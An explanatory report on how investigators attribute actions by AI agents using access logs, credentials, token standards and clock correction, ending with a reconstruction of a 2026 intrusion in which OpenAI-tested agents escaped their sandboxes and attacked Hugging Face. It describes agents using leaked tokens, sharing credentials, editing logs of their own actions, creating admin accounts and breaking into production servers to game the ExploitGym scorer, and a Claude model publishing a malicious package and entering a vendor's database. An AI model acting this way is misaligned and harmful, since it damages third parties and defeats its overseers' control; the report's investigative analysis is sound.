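Even downloads by ordinary installation programs are often automated. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, had about 100 million downloads a month, while its website had about 1.2 million unique monthly visitors. More than half of the downloads on the day Estève examined came from Amazon's versions of Linux, which suggests a great deal of automated work in Amazon's cloud. He also found that scikit-learn had 102 million downloads in May 2025, while joblib, a package it needs in order to run, had only 87 million. He considered several explanations for the difference but could not confirm any.

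Removing automated downloads from the total is difficult. PyPI's table has a field that marks build systems by settings they usually have, but it marks only 10–15% of scikit-learn's downloads. A build system without those settings looks like a person's computer, so PyPI Stats includes build systems in all its figures.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

Proving that a package ran requires different evidence from proving that it was downloaded. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while trying to solve a security exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

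The disclosure does not explain how Anthropic arrived at the number 15. But the package's hidden code could send information from a machine to a collection point that the model had set up. If the code reported from each machine that ran it, those reports would be direct evidence of execution, and they would appear in the transcript when the model read them. A count of these reports would miss any machine that ran the code offline, and it could count a machine twice if that machine ran the code twice and the reports did not identify it.

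In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that were deliberately installing new packages in sandboxes to examine them. If so, the count includes no ordinary user who had chosen the package for their own work. The package still caused harm, because one scanner leaked its credentials while installing it, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

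The assessment describes the systems as 15 hosts in one sentence and 15 third parties in the next. One security vendor may run several scanning machines, so 15 hosts could belong to fewer than 15 third parties. An investigator would have to establish who owned each machine to know how many organisations to notify.

PyPI's download records alone would not have shown that the code ran or that a credential leaked. They would probably have shown downloads by scanners, and perhaps by mirrors, across the three versions that the model published. The total could have been higher than 15, because a mirror can store a package without running it and a scanner may fetch every version. It could also have been lower, because several machines can install a package from one mirror.

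The reports did not make clear to the model whose machines had sent them. When scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic has since published the transcript, so outsiders can compare what the model saw with PyPI's public download table, which PyPI produces independently of Anthropic.

### An account is not an actor

When the model used the scanner's credentials, the vendor's database log would presumably have recorded a login by the vendor's own scanner. The entry would have correctly identified the credential but misled readers about who was using it. Every log that identifies people by their accounts has this problem, because the entry is the same whether the credential's owner, a colleague who borrowed it, a thief or a program logs in.

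OpenAI designed its research environment so that many workloads used the same credential to fetch packages from Artifactory. In May 2026, agents used this access to leave notes for one another, without needing to exploit a software flaw. The shared credential in a record's account field could show that a research workload had written a note, but not which one. To find the agent responsible, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the address of its container or a transcript containing the same note.

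Agents also used other people's credentials. The agent that searched Hugging Face for a missing file in May used a site user's token that was already public. On May 26, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to send write requests. On July 10, another agent found 14 tokens that allowed changes to Hugging Face repositories and posted them where agents in later evaluations could find them. A log of activity under those 14 accounts would identify the people whose tokens had become public, and the entries for a single account could come from several agents in separate runs.

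When the account in an access record points to the wrong user, the network address may not reveal the error. On May 26, agents placed a relay program on Hugging Face's platform, then used a second Hugging Face account through it. Hugging Face's record of a request sent this way could show a stranger's account and an address on Hugging Face's own platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

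Agents can also create accounts. When OpenAI's responders cleaned up Artifactory in July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An employee directory would not list owners for such accounts. Investigators would need the record of which existing account created them, and if that account was shared or stolen, the record would still not establish who had used it.

When a download record names someone other than the downloader, the most common reason is that the person named deliberately gave an agent their access token. Suppose Mara asks an agent to download a rainfall dataset and gives it her token. The hosting site records "mara", as it would if she had downloaded the file herself. If the agent then fetches a second dataset that she did not ask for, the site records "mara" again. Her organisation's bandwidth figures also list both transfers under her name.

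If nobody kept the agent's transcript, Mara may be unable to show that the agent made the second request. But if she downloaded the second dataset herself, she could blame the agent. The site's log fits both accounts equally well. Records from her machine might settle the matter by showing which program opened the connection, unless she and the agent were using the same browser.

### Naming the agent in the record

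The simplest way to link an access record to a run is to give every run its own credential. The operator creates a token when the run starts, records which run received it and cancels it when the run ends. If the token appears in an outside service's log, the operator can look up the run. Short-lived tokens also limit how long someone else can use a stolen one.

A token identifies a run only if no other run uses it. OpenAI's agents passed credentials to one another, so a token issued to one run could have appeared in requests by another. The operator's list of which token was issued to which run is also evidence, and someone who altered it could shift the blame for an action. Identifying runs by token is also less reliable when a service permits anonymous access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, but on July 9 agents obtained anonymous access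 tokens that were valid for a year. A log entry under such a token would not identify the run that used it.

Giving each run its own token still doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard, provides a way to identify both the user and the agent. The agent's program presents one token that represents the user and another that represents itself. An authorisation server checks them and issues a new token with the user in its subject field and the agent in its actor field. In the dataset example, a site that logged both fields could record that the rainfall agent had acted for Mara.

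The standard calls this arrangement delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token lets one party appear as another. An agent with an impersonation token would look exactly like Mara to the site. A company that adopts the standard therefore gets better attribution only if it chooses delegation and the services receiving the tokens log the actor field.

If one agent passes work to another, actor fields can be nested, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones inside. A service that logged all of them could trace a request from the last agent back to the user. Under the standard, the earlier actors are for information only, and services are not supposed to use them to decide whether to grant access. If nobody relies on those fields day to day, mistakes in them may go unnoticed until an investigation.

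A delegation token can show that Mara's agent was allowed to download datasets on her behalf, but not that she wanted this one. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, unless the system ties it to a key that only the proper holder has. The actor field may name a product used by thousands of people, in which case a separate identifier for the run is necessary.

Web Bot Auth is a set of proposals, developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, for automated programs to sign their web requests so that sites needn't rely on a self-declared client name. An agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The agent's software signs chosen parts of each request with the private key, and the receiving site fetches the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key made it, which is far better evidence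 than a client name that anybody could have typed.

The key usually belongs to the company that runs the agent, so the signature identifies that company but not the user or the run. If all of a company's agents sign with one key, the key has the same drawback as OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential, although the company may be able to find the run in its own logs. A signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. Someone who captures a signed request might also be able to resend it before the signature expires, unless the site rejects repeats.

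None of these measures would have identified the agents that used exposed Hugging Face tokens. The tokens belonged to human users, and the agents had no reason to exchange them for delegation tokens or to sign their requests. A missing signature proves little while most people and programs do not sign their requests. These measures work best for accountability in ordinary work, where operators want others to recognise their agents, and are much less useful when an agent departs from what its operator intended.

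### Dividing the work between people and an AI: GTG-1002

Attribution is even harder when people and an AI share an account and work towards the same goal. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes how a group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

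Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In its account, people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take.

Anthropic could make such an estimate because it had the requests and replies. But a provider's log does not automatically separate human work from automated work, because a prompt arrives under a customer's account whether a person typed it or a program generated it. Timing helps, since nobody can type several detailed instructions a second for long. Prompt content can help too, for example if a short message approves a plan after a long pause. Neither shows how much work people did away from Claude, such as studying the stolen data, preparing other tools or discussing next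 steps. A percentage based on Claude's activity could therefore overstate the AI's share of the whole operation.

The requests also included the model's false claims. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The targets' access logs could show which credentials had worked.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The report did not name the targets. It also left out the technical traces that security companies commonly publish after an attack, such as network addresses and the hashes of malicious files, so other organisations could not look for them in their own logs. Several security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic also did not define a unit of tactical work precisely enough for someone else to recalculate the 80–90%. The report's first version stated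 that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers could doubt the original figure on technical grounds, but only Anthropic had the log needed to work out the correct one.

The organisations that Anthropic notified were in a better position, because they could search their own access logs for the intrusion. Those logs could confirm that someone had entered and when, but not whether a person or Claude had chosen each step.

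## How are records from different systems matched?

To combine records from several systems, an investigator has to work out which entries describe the same event. A single download may leave entries with different timestamps, and some may not include the file name.

US federal agencies have to do some of this matching routinely. Control AU-6(3) in NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that those agencies apply, requires an organisation to analyse and correlate audit records across different repositories. AU-12(1) requires it to compile records from many components into one trail and keep their timestamps comparable within a tolerance that the organisation chooses. Which of these controls a system needs depends on its security baseline. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists correlation for the moderate and high baselines, while myctrl.tools' *AU-12(1) System-Wide And Time-Correlated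 Audit Trail* lists the combined trail for the high baseline only. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Its *Audit and Accountability* applies AU-12's basic duty to generate audit records to at least every system and network component that can produce them.

These controls do not specify a method. In outline, an investigator states rival explanations and lists the entries to expect if each were true. The investigator then joins entries by shared identifiers, corrects the timestamps for clock errors, puts the events in order, and looks for contradictions as well as agreements.

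### Rival explanations

An investigator who starts with a single explanation will usually find entries consistent with it, because most entries fit several explanations. For example, an access-log entry under Mara's token could record a download by her or by her agent.

Records from other layers would differ depending on who downloaded the file. If the agent did, the transcript should contain a matching tool call, and the host's records should link the connection to a process that the agent program started. If Mara did, the host's records should link the connection to a process she started, such as her browser, and the transcript should contain no matching tool call.

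By drawing up these lists early, the investigator learns which records to request first, which matters when some will expire within days. The lists also make it easier to notice when expected entries are missing.

### Identifiers that join records

The most reliable link between two logs is a request number that one system creates for a single request and the other copies into its own log. Other shared values can match more than one request. A token links all the requests made with one credential. A hash can show that two files have the same contents, but everyone who downloads the same public dataset will have files with the same hash. A network address may be shared by everyone behind a proxy. A byte count is useful if it is large and exact, because few other transfers will be 48,210,334 bytes long. A proxy that counts encrypted traffic will record slightly more than the size of the file,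 so the investigator has to allow for a small difference.

Names that agents choose for themselves are less reliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a message board where anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 one of them reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had published keys by the end of that day. A valid signature showed that the same key had signed several messages, but only the name in the key's first post tied it to a particular agent.

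Investigators can also misread a name. Wijk's team thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

The team also tried to match each post in one agent's transcript with the reading of it in another's. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, which the team considers an overcount. It thinks much of the excess came from attempted posts that never reached the board, for example because they were too long. In perhaps 2–10% of cases, the method failed to match a post with a reading of it and counted one message twice. A post in a transcript is therefore evidence that an agent tried to send a message, but the board's contents are better evidence that the message arrived.

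### Correcting the clocks

Timestamps narrow the search for matching entries, but the clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. Timestamps can also differ because logs use different time zones. NIST's AU-8 calls for timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), or in local time with a fixed or stated difference from UTC. If a log gives local time without stating that difference, an investigator in another country may place its events hours too early or too late. If a log records only whole seconds, its timestamps can't show which of two events in the same second came first.

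A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and the correct time at a given moment. Drift is the gradual change in that offset because the clock runs slightly fast or slow. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, described a clock by a function C(t), its reading at physical time t. A perfect clock has a rate, dC/dt, of exactly 1, and a good real clock stays within a small number κ of that rate:

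|dC/dt − 1| < κ

For typical crystal-controlled clocks, Lamport puts κ at about one millionth. Such a clock gains or loses up to 0.0864 seconds a day, and two of them can drift apart by twice as much. Even at the maximum rate, one such clock would take about 16 months to become 42 seconds fast. An offset of 42 seconds therefore suggests that someone set the clock wrongly or that it keeps much worse time than Lamport assumed.

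If the offset is constant, the investigator subtracts it from every timestamp in the log. If the clock drifts, the investigator needs the offset at two or more moments to estimate it at others. A server that was 40 seconds fast at noon on Monday and 44 seconds fast at noon on Wednesday was probably about 42 seconds fast at noon on Tuesday.

This estimate fails if someone reset the clock in between. Many machines also correct their own clocks from a time server, and a sudden correction can make the times in a log skip forward or back. Entries before and after the jump need different corrections. Investigators should put corrected times in a new column and leave the originals unchanged. Under NIST's AU-7, software that summarises audit records must likewise not alter their original content or time order.

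### Ordering events without trusting the clocks

Some events have an order that no clock error can change. A server cannot receive a request before a client sends it, and the client cannot receive the reply before the server sends it. Lamport's paper turns this observation into a relation called "happened before", which he writes as an arrow:

- If a and b are events in the same process, and a comes first, then a → b.
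- If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of the same message, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Another way to read a → b is that a could have affected b. If a server's log records a request arriving at 14:02:53, and the client's log records the reply ending at 14:02:38, the server's clock must be at least 15 seconds ahead of the client's, unless one of the logs is false or the entries describe different requests.

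The same reasoning gives a range for the offset between two clocks. Suppose a client sends a request when its own clock reads t₁, the server stamps the request with time s, and the client receives the reply at t₂. The server received the request between t₁ and t₂ on the client's clock, so the server's clock is ahead by at least s − t₂ and at most s − t₁. If t₁ is 13:00:00.0, s is 13:00:42.2 and t₂ is 13:00:00.4, the server's clock is between 41.8 and 42.2 seconds ahead. The range is as wide as the time between request and reply, so a download that takes half a minute gives a range half a minute wide.

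Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither could have affected the other, even if they occurred at different times. If two agents on separate machines never exchange a message, directly or indirectly, an investigator can only use the machines' clocks to determine which acted first. If their corrected times are three seconds apart and the correction could be off by five seconds, the investigator doesn't know the order, and a timeline that lists one above the other should include a note that the order is unknown.

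Some systems stamp events with a counter instead of a time. Under Lamport's rules, each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* explains that an event numbered 1 on one machine and an event numbered 3 on another may be concurrent. Telling whether events were ordered or concurrent takes a fuller set of counters called a vector clock.

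A causal order built from records misses any link made by an unrecorded message. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may give the friend's request the earlier timestamp because it has no record of the call. In the Hugging Face attack, if one agent posted a finding on the message board and another acted on it, an investigator who had only the two agents' network traffic to outside sites would have seen no link between them. Wijk and colleagues also found agents communicating in several places besides the main board, so two agents that look independent in one set of records may not have been.

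### A worked example: one file, two transfers

In this invented case, Mara's agent reports that it downloaded rainfall.csv once. The storage server's log shows two transfers of the file under her token. The investigator has four records:

| Record | Clock | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Mara's machine | One download command, started at 14:02:10 and successful at 14:02:38 |
| Proxy log | Within a second of Mara's machine | Two connections from her machine to the storage server: 14:02:11 to 14:02:24, with 19.3 million bytes received, and 14:02:25 to 14:02:37, with 48.3 million bytes received |
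| Storage server's access log | 42 seconds fast | Two GET requests for the file, at 14:02:53 and 14:03:07, both with code 200, a listed size of 48,210,334 bytes, the proxy's address and Mara's token |
| Host's file record | Mara's machine | One copy of the file, last written at 14:02:37, with 48,210,334 bytes and the published hash |

The timestamps in the server's log make it look as if the agent reported one download and then secretly made two more, because both requests appear to have arrived after its command had finished. But if that had happened, the server would have no entry for the download that produced the file.

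A test request earlier in the day had shown that the server's clock was 42 seconds fast. After subtracting 42 seconds, the requests arrived at 14:02:11 and 14:02:25, while the command was running, and each time matches the start of a connection in the proxy's log. The server logged no other requests from the proxy's address in that minute, so the investigator can pair each request with its connection.

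The investigator then compares each explanation with the records:

| Explanation | What the records should show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent downloaded the whole file twice | About 96.6 million bytes received at the proxy | Fails: the proxy received 67.6 million |
| Someone elsewhere used Mara's token | A request with no matching connection from her machine | Fails: both requests match |
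| The server logged one transfer twice | One connection in the proxy's log | Fails: there were two |
| The proxy repeated the request by itself | One connection from Mara's machine | Fails: her machine opened two |
| The connection broke and the download program tried again | A short connection, then a full one, and one saved file | Survives |
| Another program on her machine requested the file and stopped partway | The same entries | Survives |

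The proxy's byte counts are the main evidence that the two downloads were not both complete. The server's log alone could not rule that out, because it lists the full file size even for a transfer that broke off.

The second connection began a second after the first ended, which suggests a retry. If another program opened the first connection, the agent's command must have waited about 15 seconds before opening its own, which could happen if, for instance, it ran a script that did something else first. A host record linking each connection to a process would help distinguish the two explanations. It would rule out another program if it showed that one process opened both connections. Two processes would make another program more likely, unless the first was a download that failed and a script then started a new process to retry it.

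Even a single process might have read part of the file on purpose and then started again. The program's error output, or a proxy entry showing how the first connection ended, could show whether it did this or the connection broke.

If the retry explanation is right, the agent's report and the server's log are both accurate. The agent counted one command and one saved file, while the server logged two requests. An investigator who compared only the totals might have accused the agent of a false report.

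### Rebuilding the missing times in the Hugging Face transcripts

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To place the agents' actions on one timeline, the team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time in a tool result, such as the output of a command that prints the date or a fresh web response with a time in it. Often the agents could see these web responses only because they had internet access that OpenAI had not intended.

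An AI agent working for the team wrote a script to extract these known times. The script checked that each time came from the right kind of tool call and result, since a transcript may contain many dates unrelated to when the agent read them. It also discarded times that conflicted with the transcript's order, start or end. To cover the early parts of some transcripts, the team added the creation time of the agent's first post on the message board, if the team could reliably match the post to the command that made it.

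For an action between two known times, the team assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long. If t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them and the action is k steps after the first, its estimated time is:

t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

If 20 steps ran between known times of 10:00 and 10:10, and each is assumed to have taken equal time, the estimated time for an action five steps in is 10:02:30. But if the second step was a command that ran for eight minutes and the other 19 steps shared the remaining two, the action took place at about 10:08:25, nearly six minutes later than estimated.

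Actions before the first known time or after the last are harder to place. The team projected from nearby known times if there were at least four and they fell close to a straight line. Otherwise it used the transcript's approximate start or end time. It also adjusted the method for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

To test the method, the team hid a known time, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the two, repeating this for about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

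These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Each known time supplies a test case, and known times tend to come in clusters. An agent that checked the time every 30 seconds for an hour would produce more than a hundred easy cases, while a two-hour stretch with no known times would produce none, even though estimates there are the most likely to be wrong. The test also required a known time on each side of the hidden one, so it barely covered the beginnings and ends of transcripts. Hiding a known time does make the test harder, because it leaves a longer gap than the method normally has to fill, but that is unlikely to make up for the missing hard cases.

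As a second check, OpenAI supplied the correct times of 20 actions. The ten times the team had taken from tool results were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten it had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to reveal rare errors of several hours, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some times in sparse stretches may be wrong by hours. They also report finding some faults in their implementation and expect that others remain.

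The reconstruction is precise enough for most of the graphs, which count activity by the hour. It is too coarse to show which of two agents had an idea first if they acted a minute apart. Causal order can sometimes settle the question. The board records when each post was created, and no agent could have read a post before then, so any earlier estimate of a reading time is wrong.

### Agreement that adds little

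A record supports one explanation over another to the extent that the record is more likely under the first. Suppose a log entry is 20 times as likely to exist if the agent made a certain request as if someone else did. The entry multiplies the odds that the agent made the request by 20. An equally informative entry from an independent system multiplies them by 20 again, for a combined factor of 400. A copy of the first entry leaves the odds unchanged, because once that entry exists, it would be copied whoever made the request.

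When a request crosses several organisations, copied information is easy to mistake for independent evidence. In its guidance on AU-16, NIST notes that the first system often records who made the request, while later systems record only that it came from an authorised individual. Suppose Mara's employer identifies her at login and passes her agent's requests to three outside services. All three may correctly record an authorised request from that employer, but their records would not show whether the employer's system had confused Mara with a colleague. The services can still provide independent evidence of when the requests arrived and what they contained, so an investigator has to trace each field to the system that first captured it.

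Clock corrections can also make records match. In the worked example, an investigator could have found the 42-second correction by shifting the times in the server's log until its requests lined up with the proxy's connections. The matching times would then prove nothing, because the investigator had made them match. The only evidence left would be the 14-second gap between the two requests, which is the same in both logs. Taking the correction from the test request avoids this problem because that request had nothing to do with the disputed download. Similarly, if the team dated part of a reconstructed transcript from the agent's first board post, the transcript's estimated time for that post cannot confirm the time on the board.

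OpenAI's agents commonly edited the logs of their own actions when they could reach those logs. The edits did not affect the transcripts that Wijk's team analysed, because a different mechanism had recorded them. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the copy of the message board and the correct times for the 20 actions. Agreement among these records is good evidence against a fault in one logging program, but weaker evidence against an error in how OpenAI selected or exported the data. Hugging Face's own logs did not depend on how OpenAI recorded or selected data.

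## What did the records establish in the OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. Although OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, it did not realise that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

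Most of the times below, all in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report. The first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that are misusing Artifactory |
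| July 5 | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access to Artifactory, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| July 11, 04:38 | An agent first obtains internal data from a Hugging Face production server |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs the first confirmed command on such a server |
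| July 13, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the intrusion |

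### Who held what

Hugging Face's systems automatically report events and measurements, known as telemetry. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated security signals in this telemetry from everyday noise, and the company noticed the intrusion when several of those signals fitted together.

Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' own logs while it was fighting off the intrusion. The logs came from an outside code sandbox that the agents had used to run the campaign. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

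OpenAI held the records from its side of the intrusion. Artifactory's storage contained the agents' message board, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. The copy included about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also had its security alerts, the agents' transcripts with their chains of thought, and logs from WebCache, its web-access service.

Some of the other evidence was on services that neither company ran. Between July 9 and 13, the agents stored files under a user's account at a platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account's credentials had already leaked publicly. The agents also left material where outsiders could find it, in public repositories on Hugging Face and behind links from a public link-shortening service.

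Hugging Face could see requests arriving and commands running on its servers, but not what happened inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI could look up what its agents had sent and received, but not what Hugging Face had noticed or done about it.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

On July 16, Hugging Face said it had more than 17,000 recorded events. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's online replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

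The investigators worked mainly from the logs recovered from the outside sandbox. They mapped the actions in those logs to shell commands and to answers submitted to the evaluation. They then looked for corresponding events in Hugging Face's logs, particularly from its dataset-processing machines, its programming interface and the container environment where the intruder's commands had run.

The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal cluster, so the investigators could not simply look for connections between the two. But the agents got the output of their commands back through Hugging Face's public interface and datasets, so a single command could leave an entry in the sandbox's log, a trace on a Hugging Face server and a result in a dataset.

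Such matches matter because the agents had administrator rights on the outside sandbox and could have changed its logs. The summary does not give the number of actions found in both sets of logs. The agents had also encrypted many of their payloads (the code and data they sent), and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. About 28% of the actions took place before July 11, when the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's own servers probably recorded few of these earlier actions, and the reconstruction would have depended on the recovered logs for the rest.

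The total is a minimum because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so the total is also a poor measure of damage.

Hugging Face wrote that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI later reported that agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The two statements are compatible because Hugging Face's source code and credentials are not customer content. A reader who saw only Hugging Face's statement would underestimate how far the agents got.

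Hugging Face has corrected its account of how long the intrusion lasted. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it now distinguishes the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the activity inside its own infrastructure, which lasted about two and a half. The difference affects which logs an investigator needs to search and which security measures were in place at the time.

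The two companies' times also differ in at least one place. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, agents ran the first recovered command with administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on July 9. In OpenAI's table, the first confirmed execution of any code in the Modal customer's sandbox was at 08:30, and the first confirmed administrator access was at 11:34. OpenAI may have lacked a record of an earlier agent's work, or the companies may be describing different machines. The gap of 7 hours and 33 minutes between the administrator times is unlikely to be a time-zone mistake, because no two time zones differ by that amount.

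### The match of July 20

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while investigating an alert about a system other than Hugging Face. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They then examined the files agents had stored in the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

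*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In that account, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's written report states more cautiously that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, which raised the possibility that the incident was the same. Hugging Face then reported that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its own investigation.

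None of these links would have been enough by itself. Some Hugging Face users' tokens were already publicly exposed, so an agent could have held one without breaking into anything. The Organization 1 credentials had also leaked, so an unrelated intruder could have used the same account. If that intruder had broken into Hugging Face and stored the stolen credentials in the account, OpenAI would have found them beside its own agents' files. Both companies would then have seen the same account and credentials, even though OpenAI's agents had not stolen the credentials.

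The server name makes this explanation unlikely, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use or mention a package server inside OpenAI's research environment. The timing of the revocations also makes it less likely. Hugging Face had identified the two credentials as stolen before OpenAI asked about them, so OpenAI's request could not have influenced which credentials Hugging Face identified.

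Hugging Face's records alone would have left the source uncertain. The server name pointed to OpenAI, but an employee or an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could also have been responsible. The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and a smaller number used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. On July 16, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack, and suggested either a commercially hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

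OpenAI's transcripts recorded the attack, but they were among the records of tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI had no reason to search them for an intrusion at Hugging Face. Even a transcript of a successful break-in could not have shown whether Hugging Face had detected it.

Once the companies had made the connection, they could check it in other ways. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder on July 13, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined for METR show the agents losing access at that time. Activity on the message board also peaked on July 11, the day for which Hugging Face recovered the most actions.

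### How many agents took part?

Hugging Face's first disclosure described an "autonomous agent framework" that used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The summary of its July 27 timeline refers to "the agent". On August 26, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

Hugging Face could hardly have worked out that number from its own evidence, because many agents worked through the same outside sandbox and shared stolen credentials, so their actions would have looked much alike. The company may also have used "the agent" to mean the whole system, as people call a criminal group "the attacker", so the singular was not necessarily a mistake.

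Wijk's team could count agents because OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected because they contained the board's location. The team matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and used AI to classify what each agent was working on. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

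Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. An agent could take part without entering Hugging Face's servers, because the agents also passed tools, results and assignments to one another on the board.

OpenAI's report attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the research model. Wijk and colleagues name two agents. Early on July 11, one found the first way to extract internal data, and the other first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon. OpenAI may have meant the model in general rather than a single run. Either way, a few agents could have made the decisive discoveries while hundreds of others used or extended them.

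The transcripts also help explain why Hugging Face's count of recovered actions fell by almost half between July 11 and 12. Wijk's team found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators it had identified, ended around the start of July 12, though it does not know why. From the counts alone, Hugging Face might have concluded that its defences were working or that the intruder was losing interest.

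Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, also describes a swarm of 700 agents. Its own evidence is payloads that the agents left online, which would not provide such a count by themselves, so the figure probably comes from Wijk and colleagues rather than from new evidence.

### What were the agents after?

According to all the main accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, but the accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. The records it had were consistent with this, since the datasets the agents accessed appeared to contain challenges and solutions. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions.

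Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. They hoped to learn how this check worked from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face.

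If the agents could already produce flags, they would have gained little by stealing more. A stolen solution might still have helped an agent whose task was solvable, by showing how to exploit the target properly. But many of the agents on the board were very confident that their tasks were impossible.

Some of OpenAI's figures support this interpretation. Its version of the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible, and an agent might search for a solution even if none exists. Still, the agents most involved with the board were usually those with the least chance of finding a valid solution to steal.

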